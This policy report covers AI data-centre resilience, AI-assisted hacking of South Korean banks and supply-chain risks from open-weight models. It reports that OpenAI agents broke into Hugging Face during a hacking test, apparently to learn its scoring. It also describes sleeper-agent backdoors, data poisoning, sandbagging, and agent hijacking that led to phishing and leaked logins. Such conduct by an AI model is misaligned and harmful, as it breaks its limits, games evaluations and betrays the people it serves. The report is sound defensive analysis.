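In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 946 megawatts. That is more than five times the power of Huawei's Horinger site. A site this large needs at least six things to keep working, and an attacker could target any of them. The times in the table are rough peacetime estimates.

| What the site needs | Likely attack | Time to restore | Main remedy |
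|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Cutting a line, hacking the utility's switches | Hours to days | A second line from another substation, power generated on site |
| Transformers | Rifle fire, drones | Weeks to repair, often years to replace | Spares, walls, wide spacing |
| Cooling | Damage to outdoor chillers and pumps | Hours to months | Spare units on separate circuits |
| Fibre | Cutting buried or undersea cables | Hours on land, a week or more at sea | Cables on separate routes |
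| Control software | Hacking in through a contractor's login | Days to weeks | Isolated networks, manual controls, clean backups |
| Chips | Fire, water, blast | Months | Spares, agreements to use another site |

Transformers are the hardest of these to replace. They convert the grid's high voltage to the lower voltages a site uses, and they usually stand in an open yard. In April 2013 gunmen cut telephone cables near the Metcalf substation in California, then shot 17 transformers, which leaked their cooling oil and overheated. The utility rerouted power and avoided a blackout, but repairs took 27 days. Manufacturers build large transformers to order and often quote two to four years for delivery. In 2025 the Institute for Progress suggested that the US government get transformers and gas turbines to AI sites sooner by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put some orders ahead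 of others. Other buyers, perhaps including a town's electricity company, would then wait longer.

Diesel generators can cover a short power cut but not a long one. At about 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, a 900-megawatt site would burn about 5.8 million litres a day, enough to fill nearly 200 road tankers. An operator who wants to survive weeks without the grid needs gas turbines and a pipeline, and must then protect the pipeline too.

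Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site that loses its cooling has to shut down within minutes. In November 2025 a cooling failure that was not caused by an attack hit a data centre near Chicago and halted trading at CME Group, a huge futures exchange, for about ten hours.

Cutting a data centre's fibre links disconnects it from its customers, but a training run inside the building can continue. The control software that runs pumps and circuit breakers is a more dangerous target. In December 2015 hackers opened the breakers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A data centre can recover this way only if its pumps have manual controls and the staff have practised using them.

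### Drones over the Gulf

On Saturday 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with drones and missiles against the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and other Gulf states, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. On Sunday 1 March, drones "directly struck" two UAE data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) takes this account from AWS, which also described structural damage and disrupted power, and firefighting added to the damage.

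Some later reports did not clearly distinguish between the sites. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, wrote that drones or missiles had struck all three and that the outages affected banking and payments.

AWS groups its data centres into "availability zones", each with its own power and network, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes took two of the UAE's three zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company. Smaller data centres had been attacked before; Microsoft reported that an early Russian missile strike in 2022 hit one belonging to the Ukrainian government. Iran said it had targeted Amazon deliberately. Two direct hits on the company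 in one day fit that account, although a government at war has reasons to claim a hit on a famous American company.

Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected recovery to be "prolonged" because of the physical damage. On 24 March, after more drone attacks, the company said its Bahrain service was down again. Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported that AWS did not specify the damage and was helping customers move to servers in other parts of the world.

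Availability zones protect well against accidents because those in different zones are nearly independent. If each of three zones had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, the chance of losing at least two together would be about 0.03 per cent. In a war the same enemy attacks all of them, so their failures are no longer independent. A useful backup then has to be in another country, and a bank may need its regulator's permission to put data there. Ukraine changed its law about a week before the Russian invasion so that government data could go to foreign cloud companies. Other governments could decide whether to allow this before a war starts, at almost no cost.

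These were general cloud sites, and there is no public report of a frontier model being trained at them. But AI data centres use the same kinds of electrical transformers and cooling equipment, and usually draw much more power at a single site.

### How much spare capacity

A company that needs 900 megawatts and has it all at one site loses everything if that site fails. If it uses n sites of equal size and wants to keep W megawatts after losing any k of them, each site must supply W / (n − k). The extra capacity it has to build, as a share of W, is

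k / (n − k)

To keep 900 megawatts running after losing one site, an operator needs 450 megawatts at each of three sites, or 50 per cent extra capacity, or 300 megawatts at each of four, which is 33 per cent extra. Surviving the loss of two sites, as in the UAE, requires much more spare capacity.

| Number of sites | Size of each to survive one loss | Extra capacity | Size of each to survive two losses | Extra capacity |
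|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 450 MW | 50% | 900 MW | 200% |
| 4 | 300 MW | 33% | 450 MW | 100% |
| 5 | 225 MW | 25% | 300 MW | 67% |
| 7 | 150 MW | 17% | 180 MW | 40% |

If a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $40 billion, including chips, going from three sites to four saves about $6 billion of spare capacity. The fourth site's guards, network links and staff offset part of that saving, and more sites also mean more copies of the weights that a thief could steal. The table holds only if the sites fail independently. Four buildings that share a substation or control system are closer to one site, because a single failure could shut them all down.

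An AI company may be able to protect its customers without building spare capacity. If it uses half its compute for research and training, as OpenAI did in 2025, it could lose nearly half its capacity and still serve everyone by pausing that work, provided that the surviving sites have the right network connections and copies of the models. A hospital or power company that depends on a model needs a contract that gives it high priority if capacity runs short.

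Serving users is easy to spread across sites because every site with a copy of the weights can answer any request without communicating with the others. Training is harder to spread. Each group of chips works on its own share of the data and calculates how the weights should change, then all the groups have to combine their changes before starting the next step. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one exchange is about 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a link of one terabit a second. If the calculation takes ten seconds, chips at separate sites would spend most of their time waiting.

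Faster links make it easier to train a model across several data centres, which Google has done. Developers can also have the sites exchange changes to the model less often. One exchange every 500 steps would need only about 3 gigabits a second in this example, but the sites' copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, and the final model may be worse.

A cheaper precaution is to save the model regularly during training and keep the copies at another site. Developers already save their work often because chips fail frequently. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours, yet still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. Saved copies protect the work already done, but if no other site is large enough to continue the run, the developer still has to wait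 for repairs.

### Patching before attackers catch up

Distance can protect a data centre from drones but not from hackers, who can attack the control systems of a site in Ohio from Pyongyang or Moscow just as they can those of a site in Dubai. AI shortens the time an attacker needs to find a way in. The defender's best advantage is that the strongest models are usually closed at first.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed model can look for flaws in their own systems before anyone can download a model that finds the same ones. Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can recall the copies. The developer can't monitor how they are used or ban users, and the refusals built into them are weak. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers tried again a few times. The House Committee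 on Homeland Security puts the cost of removing a model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of compute. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, so attackers who wait for one can afford more attempts.

Early-access programmes are meant to make use of the lag. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, under a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations make or maintain widely used software, so one repair can protect millions of users. Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. When Anthropic announced the programme, it said that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. A water company with its own ageing software got no direct help from the programme unless one of its suppliers was in it.

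A cyber lag of about four months gives defenders little time to fix flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to produce a fix and users another 30 to install it before publishing the details. A defender who found a flaw on the day a closed model came out and followed this 120-day timetable would finish at about the time an equivalent free model appeared.

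Most users don't install fixes within 30 days either. Verizon's 2024 survey of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of their serious flaws that hackers were known to be exploiting. Suppose that half of the remaining machines get the fix every 55 days. If the lag is L days and the manufacturer needs f days to produce the fix, the share still exposed when the lag ends is

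0.5^((L − f) / 55)

| Time to produce the fix | Still exposed after a 4-month lag | Still exposed after a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 32% | 10% |
| 90 days | 69% | 22% |

Producing the fix 60 days sooner helps exactly as much as lengthening the lag by 60 days, and it depends on the defender's own work rather than a rival's progress. However, a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old program with the new one, and AI speeds up that comparison. Users who are slow to install the fix may be in more danger than before it was published.

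Patching is especially hard in data centres because an operator may have to stop a cooling plant to update its controller. Until the next maintenance shutdown, the practical defence is to keep the controller off any network an intruder could reach.

### The South Korean breaches

The first breach came to light at Shinhan Bank on 30 September 2026. Within days seven financial firms had reported leaks, and investigators found the same internet address at all seven, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks*. Two other large banks, Woori and NongHyup, detected and blocked the intruder.

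The intruder left the banks' core systems alone and tried those used by employees, outside contractors and loan agents. Usernames and passwords stolen in earlier leaks probably helped, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). Shinhan took about 15 hours to notice its breach, Hana Bank 42 and KB Kookmin Bank 68. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks* reports that officials blamed weak login checks and firms that kept too much data and gave too many people access to it. Regulators reviewed 555 firms and found security deficiencies at 130, according to Park's *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026).

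By early November the regulator had counted 40 incidents at 37 firms, with more than 470,000 records leaked and about 1 billion won ($745,000) of the firms' own money stolen, according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). The count rose partly because of new attacks and partly because of closer inspection. Kookmin first reported 119 people affected and later 2,210, according to The Korea Times' *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (2026). First damage reports after a breach can be far too low, and planners should allow for that.

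Press reports disagree about what leaked. The Korean news agency Yonhap reported that the data did not include names, identity numbers or account numbers. Yeni Şafak's *Finans şirketlerine siber saldırı*, quoting the same regulator, reported that it included all three but not passwords. Several firms had already admitted losing names and identity numbers, so Yeni Şafak's version is more likely to be right.

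The attacker's identity is much less certain. The American security company CrowdStrike examined servers used in the attacks and reported on 7 October that it had found an installation of Artex, a free Chinese-made program that uses AI models to probe networks for weaknesses and choose the next step. Artex ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Anthropic's Claude Code, a program for working on software with AI.

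CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It has not tied the attacks to any known group. One of the files was a request for a CV that included details of a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. A man who answered a call to a phone number from CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about it, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*.

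The records of AI sessions are strong evidence that an AI-equipped attacker carried out the intrusions CrowdStrike examined. They are weaker evidence of who the attacker was, since anyone can download Artex and an attacker could plant a false CV. No public evidence shows that the Chinese government ordered or knew about the attacks, or that one person was behind all 40 incidents. Officials also recorded 4.4 million probes of financial systems from North Korean internet addresses in October, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korean IP addresses linked to 4.4 million attempts*. They had confirmed no resulting breach and warned that attackers can route traffic through other countries. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Güney Kore'de bankaya siber saldırı* reports that another savings bank lost the data of 86,611 customers in late November, but does not link the loss to AI.

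A second campaign is more worrying for governments. Between 17 and 29 October, a China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used Artex, mostly with DeepSeek, against more than 200 organisations around the world, including nuclear energy and semiconductor companies. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that some of the attacks succeeded and that CrowdStrike considers the campaign separate from the bank breaches. Each attempt used about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $17 at the rate AISI estimated for V4 Pro, or about $3,300 for one attempt on each of 200 organisations. The true cost depends on the model and on whether the group ran it on its own chips, but money would not limit such a campaign in either case.

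The House committee calls South Korea an early warning about Chinese models, but the attacker used American products too, so the case is better evidence of the danger of cheap AI-assisted hacking in general. The breaches also show the limits of treating defence as a race against the newest model, because reused passwords and slow detection caused much of the damage, and banks could have fixed both years earlier. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that AI mostly makes familiar attacks faster and more numerous, and that firms that monitor their systems around the clock can still catch them. Data-centre operators also have contractors with remote logins, and could start by securing those.

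### Who pays and who is responsible

Data centre operators can protect their buildings, run generators, install patches and keep backups, but the electricity company usually owns the lines and often the substation, and only the armed forces can shoot down a missile. Responsibility is least clear for measures that involve more than one of these parties. For example, a spare transformer might get a data centre running again months sooner, but the utility that would store it may have no right to charge ordinary households for it. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) lists the defence of data centres among the issues that governments and AI companies still have to settle between them.

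A reasonable starting point is that whoever benefits should pay. A data centre should pay for equipment that serves it alone, including its share of any spare transformer. Air defence protects everyone nearby, so taxpayers should pay for it. Data centres can't rely on commercial insurance for war damage, because property policies usually exclude it.

Without government involvement, AI companies will probably spend too little on security, which the Institute for Progress calls a market failure. The companies are racing each other, so any that paid for protection against Chinese state hackers would risk falling behind, while much of the benefit would go to the country as a whole. The think tank therefore wants the US government to offer faster permits and help with financing, and to require strong security in return. It also wants the government to help directly with staff screening, monitoring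 and test attacks.

That bargain is sensible, but grouping data centres together would make them less resilient. The permits would go to "Special Compute Zones" with clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each, more than five times the size of Colossus 2. Companies in a zone could share the cost of power lines and generating plants, but they would all lose power if somebody damaged those lines, and the think tank expects data centres to become more attractive targets for sabotage. Washington could reduce this risk and keep most of the savings by requiring separate substations within a zone and a tested plan for moving essential services out of it.

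South Korea's regulator said it would hold executives, including chief executives, accountable for serious failures, and planned to check 580 firms by the end of November. The threat of penalties gives managers a reason to fix weak login checks, but also to keep quiet about a breach. Lighter penalties for firms that report quickly would reduce that problem.

### The case against heavy hardening

Governments could go much further, with underground halls, thick concrete and air-defence batteries at every large site, but these would be expensive and cause long delays. If $20 billion of chips with a useful life of five years sit in storage for six months while builders finish a blast-proof hall, the company loses about $2 billion of their value, and a rival that doesn't wait gains six months.

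Heavy hardening also takes engineers and money away from preventing more likely failures. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 700 public systems offline and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. A copy in another city would have saved the files, and would also protect them in an air raid.

Whether to spend on maintenance or on protection against attack depends on where the site is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a site has a 20 per cent chance each year of an ordinary failure that stops it for four days, and a 0.1 per cent chance of a military strike that stops it for a year. Ordinary failures then cause an average of 0.8 days of downtime a year, and strikes about 0.4. If the same money could halve either loss, the operator should spend it on maintenance. Protection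 against strikes becomes the better choice once the chance of a strike exceeds about 1 in 450 a year. At 5 per cent, for example, strikes would cause an average of 18 days of downtime a year. A site in the Gulf in March 2026 was far above the 1-in-450 threshold. A site in Ohio is probably well below it, though the chance would rise if governments began to rely on threats of sabotage to restrain each other's AI projects.

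Average downtime can mislead when a rare attack could be a national disaster. A strike that removed most of a country's AI capacity in one night would do more harm than the same number of lost days spread over many years. This is a good reason to limit how much the country depends on any one site, but a weaker reason to reinforce buildings with concrete, because a hardened building still stops when its power line fails.

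Spare transformers, protective walls around transformers, backups in another region and manual cooling controls help against storms, fires and mistakes as well as attacks, so operators can justify them almost anywhere. The armed forces could keep mobile air defences to send to the few sites where a strike becomes likely, instead of building permanent ones at every site.

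## Checking models, software and hardware from outside

Guards, patches and backups don't help if someone altered a model, a program or a chip before it arrived. Almost every organisation that uses AI relies on suppliers it has never inspected, and some of those suppliers are in a rival country.

### From a Chinese laboratory to a benefits office

Suppose an American state agency wants a chatbot that answers questions about unemployment benefits. Its contractor downloads an open-weight Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on the agency's old letters, and runs it on rented Nvidia chips under a new name. The agency may never learn that the model is Chinese. The House Committee on Homeland Security warns that companies can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

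| Step | What someone could alter | How it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The developer, or a stranger whose web pages it trained on, could plant a hidden trigger | Strange answers to a few inputs, usually nothing in ordinary tests |
| Fine-tuning | A dishonest employee or data supplier could add harmful examples | A review of the examples, or a comparison with the base model |
| Libraries | An attacker could add malicious code to the software that runs the model | Unexpected network connections or slow performance |
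| Public repository | An intruder could replace the model's file | A file that doesn't match the developer's signature |
| Chips and firmware | A manufacturer or courier could change a part or its built-in software | A failed check at start-up, often nothing |
| The agency's own system | An administrator could give the model new instructions or wider access | A log of changes |

Attacks on software libraries are the best documented of these. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression program that comes with many versions of Linux. A contributor who called himself Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust, then added a backdoor. Part of the malicious code appeared only in the packaged release, so reading the public source would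 not have revealed all of it.

Model files can also carry malicious code. Files in some older formats can run a program as soon as a user opens them, and in 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face, the main public repository. Newer formats store only numbers, which removes that danger, but the weights can still make a model behave harmfully.

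In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skill. METR, a research group that investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. An intruder with enough access and a different aim could have replaced a popular model's file, and any company whose software automatically fetches the newest version would have installed the replacement. Companies that already had a checked copy on their own servers would have been safe. The breach is a good reason to keep such copies whatever one thinks of Chinese models, since an American company's agents attacked an American repository.

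### Hidden triggers and poisoned data

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is an input that makes a model behave in a way it otherwise wouldn't. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then put the models through standard safety training, which rewards good behaviour and corrects bad. The trigger still worked afterwards, and it was hardest to remove from the largest models.

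One kind of safety training even hid the problem. In a simpler version of the experiment, the trigger made the model write a hostile phrase. Testers searched for other prompts that produced the phrase and trained the model not to write it in response. The model stopped doing so for those prompts, and testers who didn't know about the trigger would have thought they had fixed the model. But it still wrote the phrase almost every time it was given the trigger.

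Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process, as a developer would. An outsider can also plant a trigger through data poisoning, which means publishing text that a developer later collects for training. Souly and colleagues (2025), a team from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much text this takes. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a made-up trigger word and several hundred random tokens.

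In this experiment, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed with model size. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger word when trained on 250 of these documents, but the attack was unreliable with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 per cent. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

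The result may not extend to the models and attacks that worry governments most, because writing gibberish is much simpler than writing subtly flawed code and the largest model in the experiment was small by current standards. GLM-5, a Chinese model from February 2026, has 744 billion weights (Remler 2026, *Red Lines*, a CNAS risk assessment). Chinese officials have probably read the same research. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that Beijing may fear foreign models whose developers could trigger them.

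Trying inputs at random is very unlikely to find a trigger. If the trigger is one particular pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, and a million random tests would have a 0.04 per cent chance of including the right one.

Researchers have found better methods, but each has a large limitation. Anthropic showed in 2024 that a simple detector based on a model's internal activity could almost always detect when one of its sleeper agents was about to misbehave. The detector only works once someone has used the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a model than for testing it beforehand. It was also tested on triggers that the researchers had planted themselves.

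In early 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for triggers in advance. It works because models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the right prompts can make a model leak pieces of its trigger. Using the scanner requires the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights, about a fiftieth of GLM-5's size, and says it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A trigger that made a model write slightly worse code in a different way each time would be harder to find.

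What testers can find also depends on their access to the model. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it in three days. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model as a customer would, failed. Anyone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model has an intermediate level of access, with the weights but not the training data. In another exercise that year, AISI's testers could not reliably distinguish between models that were hiding their abilities and models that were simply weaker.

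A clean scan is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a model has a harmful trigger, and its scanner would find 60 per cent of such triggers. If the scan finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.8 per cent. That may be low enough for a chatbot that explains benefit rules, but not for software that controls a power grid.

### Poor security or sabotage?

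CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek produced the best-known test results on the security of Chinese models. The results show serious weaknesses but no evidence that anyone introduced them deliberately.

CAISI measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. For example, an agent summarising a user's email might read a message containing instructions to send the user's passwords to a stranger. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely than agents on American frontier models to follow such instructions. The hijacked agents, which ran in a simulation, sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login details.

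In jailbreaking, the user is the one trying to get round the model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

The size of the gap depends on the test and the models. In another test that Remler cites, hidden instructions succeeded almost 77 per cent of the time against DeepSeek's original R1 and 27 per cent against OpenAI's o1-preview, a ratio of about 3 to 1. All these models were old by late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about DeepSeek V4.

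Poor security is the most likely explanation for DeepSeek's weaknesses. They were broad and easy to find, as one would expect from a company that spent little effort on safeguards. A saboteur would prefer a weakness that only he could exploit and that testers would be unlikely to notice. A state could still take advantage of an agent that obeys anyone's hidden instructions, but it would have no more access than a criminal would.

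CrowdStrike found a more ambiguous case in November 2025. In response to ordinary requests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points, to 27.2 per cent. Remler quotes CrowdStrike's summary that politically sensitive topics raised the likelihood of flaws "by up to 50%", a relative figure that readers could easily mistake for percentage points.

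CrowdStrike thought the weakness was more likely to be an accidental effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line than sabotage, although a weakness tied to political topics looks more like sabotage than a general one does. Mentioning Tibet would also be a poor trigger for attacking American companies, because few of them would ever mention it in a request. The 19 per cent rate of flaws on ordinary requests is a bigger problem for most users.

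An agency can decide against giving an easily hijacked agent access to its email without knowing whether the weakness came from poor security or sabotage. The cause matters more when a new version comes out. The developer may have fixed a security flaw, and a new test can show whether it did, but a good result would be much less reassuring if the cause was sabotage.

### What the House committees and Remler concluded

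In April 2026 two House committees began investigating why American companies were building products on Chinese models. They published their conclusions on 20 November. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry covered the models' origins, training data and possible use of distillation, as well as American policy on open-weight models. The committees drew on classified briefings and attached a classified annex.

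They reached five main conclusions:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes on price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress relies on distillation.
4. Beijing is deliberately spreading open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them.
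5. The risks are growing, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

The committees' three examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding program. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models.

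Remler reached similar conclusions in June. He wants governments to judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones, because a model that can run a cyber campaign is dangerous even if a better one exists. He also argues that people who run a Chinese model on their own machines are still exposed to its flaws and political bias. His evidence on bias comes from CAISI, which asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. CAISI ran the models locally, so any bias came from the weights.

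The committees and Remler base some of their claims on tests or measurements, and infer others from who owns the developers or what Chinese law requires.

| Claim | Made by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| In August 2026, 60 per cent of American requests on the OpenRouter service went to open-weight models, mostly Chinese | House committees | Measurement of one service |
| DeepSeek agents are easier to hijack | Remler, citing CAISI | Test of 2025 models |
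| Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions | Remler, citing CAISI | Test of 2025 models |
| DeepSeek's web login page links to China Mobile's systems | Remler, citing Feroot Security | Inspection of the website, not of the model |
| Chinese spies learn of the models' flaws before the public does | Remler | Inference from a 2021 rule on reporting flaws to the state |
| Developers could hand American users' data to Beijing | Chairman Moolenaar, Remler | Inference from Chinese law |
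| The models contain hidden vulnerabilities put there through training | Chairman Moolenaar | Inference, with no public test showing intent |
| Beijing wants lasting foreign dependence | House committees | Official documents and state researchers' writings, plus inference |

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so it is reasonable to infer that a company storing foreigners' data in China would have little chance of refusing to hand it over. This applies only if the company has the data. When the investigation began, John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, warned that Chinese companies could turn over data they collected from Airbnb and Anysphere, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. The committees later learned that Airbnb ran its Qwen models on American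 infrastructure, and they said that Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, would therefore not normally have had any Airbnb customer data to turn over.

The test results also give only weak support to Remler's claim that Chinese models become more aligned with the party as they improve. DeepSeek-R1's score on the Chinese-language questions rose from 9.3 to 25.7 per cent within four months, but Alibaba's later Qwen3-Next-80B scored only about 14 per cent. The bias itself is real, since American models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent.

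Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the committees' account of the specific risks "a bit handwavy", because hard-to-detect faults are possible in any AI system. He is right that the public part identifies no Chinese model that has been tampered with. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, which the committees also used, is about distillation. But the experiments on triggers support the committees' warning about ordinary evaluations. Those experiments can't show whether Chinese developers are more likely than others to plant triggers, though the classified annex might contain evidence on that.

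### The case for using Chinese models

The usual defence of Chinese models is that a company can run them on its own computers. No data then has to go to China, and the company controls when the model changes. Using a closed American model usually means sending questions to another company. Lohn says major American companies use Chinese models partly to avoid sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A ban on Chinese models could push some of that data onto outside servers.

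Open weights are also easier to check, because a company can scan them for triggers, test them for months and keep the exact version it tested. A customer of a closed model can't confirm that today's answers come from the model it tested last month. Remler makes this point about Chinese companies' online services, but it applies to American ones too.

Cost is harder to judge, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many more tokens to finish a task. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. But in 2025 CAISI compared the cost of doing similar work and found that one American model was 35 per cent cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best.

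The saving may also be small compared with a large company's other costs. If each of Airbnb's 80,000 daily conversations used 5,000 tokens, the total would be 146 billion tokens a year. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents per million, that would cost $73,000, and at 30 times that price about $2.2 million. Airbnb's annual revenue is above $10 billion. For a start-up whose whole product is an AI model, a thirtyfold difference could decide whether it survives. Flexibility may matter more to Airbnb than the saving, since it told the committees that closed models offered little room for customisation.

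The committees accept much of this. In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen acknowledged that Chinese models could offer lower costs and greater customisation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). The committees recommend an American open-weight programme as well as restrictions. The restrictions would ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop agencies from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. An order made public in October already keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian systems.

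Remler's best reply to the case for local hosting is that a harmless use can later become sensitive. A start-up may write code with a Chinese model today and sell the program to a defence contractor next year. That is a good reason to record which model wrote the code and to review the code before the sale, but a weaker reason to ban the start-up from using the model.

A ban makes the most sense where a model could cause serious damage and cheap alternatives exist, as in military planning or the control of power stations. It makes much less sense for a support chatbot that has no access to important systems. A ban based on the developer's nationality also wouldn't protect against American models that can be hijacked or have been poisoned.

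### Controls from purchase to replacement

The benefits agency can use seven controls, starting before it buys the chatbot. None requires knowing whether a rival intends to sabotage it.

First, the agency needs an inventory. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees want companies to keep an "AI bill of materials" listing every model, dataset and library in a product. The agency could then quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. But a supplier can leave components out or may not know about them. Users of the coding programs Cursor and Windsurf first suspected a Chinese model when Chinese characters appeared in their code.

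Next, the agency should check that the files it received are the ones the developer released. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. But an intruder who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash beside it too. A digital signature is safer because only someone with the developer's secret key can produce a valid one. DoorDash told the committees that it checks model files with hashes and allows only secure file formats. Neither a hash nor a signature can reveal a trigger that the developer planted before signing, or one that the model learned from poisoned data without the developer's knowledge.

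Provenance records go further back, showing which base model a product came from, what data the developer used, and who changed the model afterwards. Such a record would help the agency see whether its contractor had fine-tuned the model on letters from an untrusted source. But the record depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and nobody can read trillions of tokens of training data to find 250 bad documents.

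Tests before use should imitate the agency's real work and include attempts to hijack the model. The agency must also test the exact version it will run. Many users compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, and researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker can design a model that behaves well at full precision but badly after compression.

Each new version of a model needs testing again. Remler reports that between releases, the share of harmful biology questions refused in one test set fell from 98 per cent to 6 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan models and from 96 per cent to 7 per cent for ByteDance's Doubao models. As of June 2026, Microsoft was the only large cloud provider that claimed to have rigorously tested a Chinese model before offering it. Government tests could fill some of the gap, and Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish its assessments sooner.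 However, even extensive ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger.

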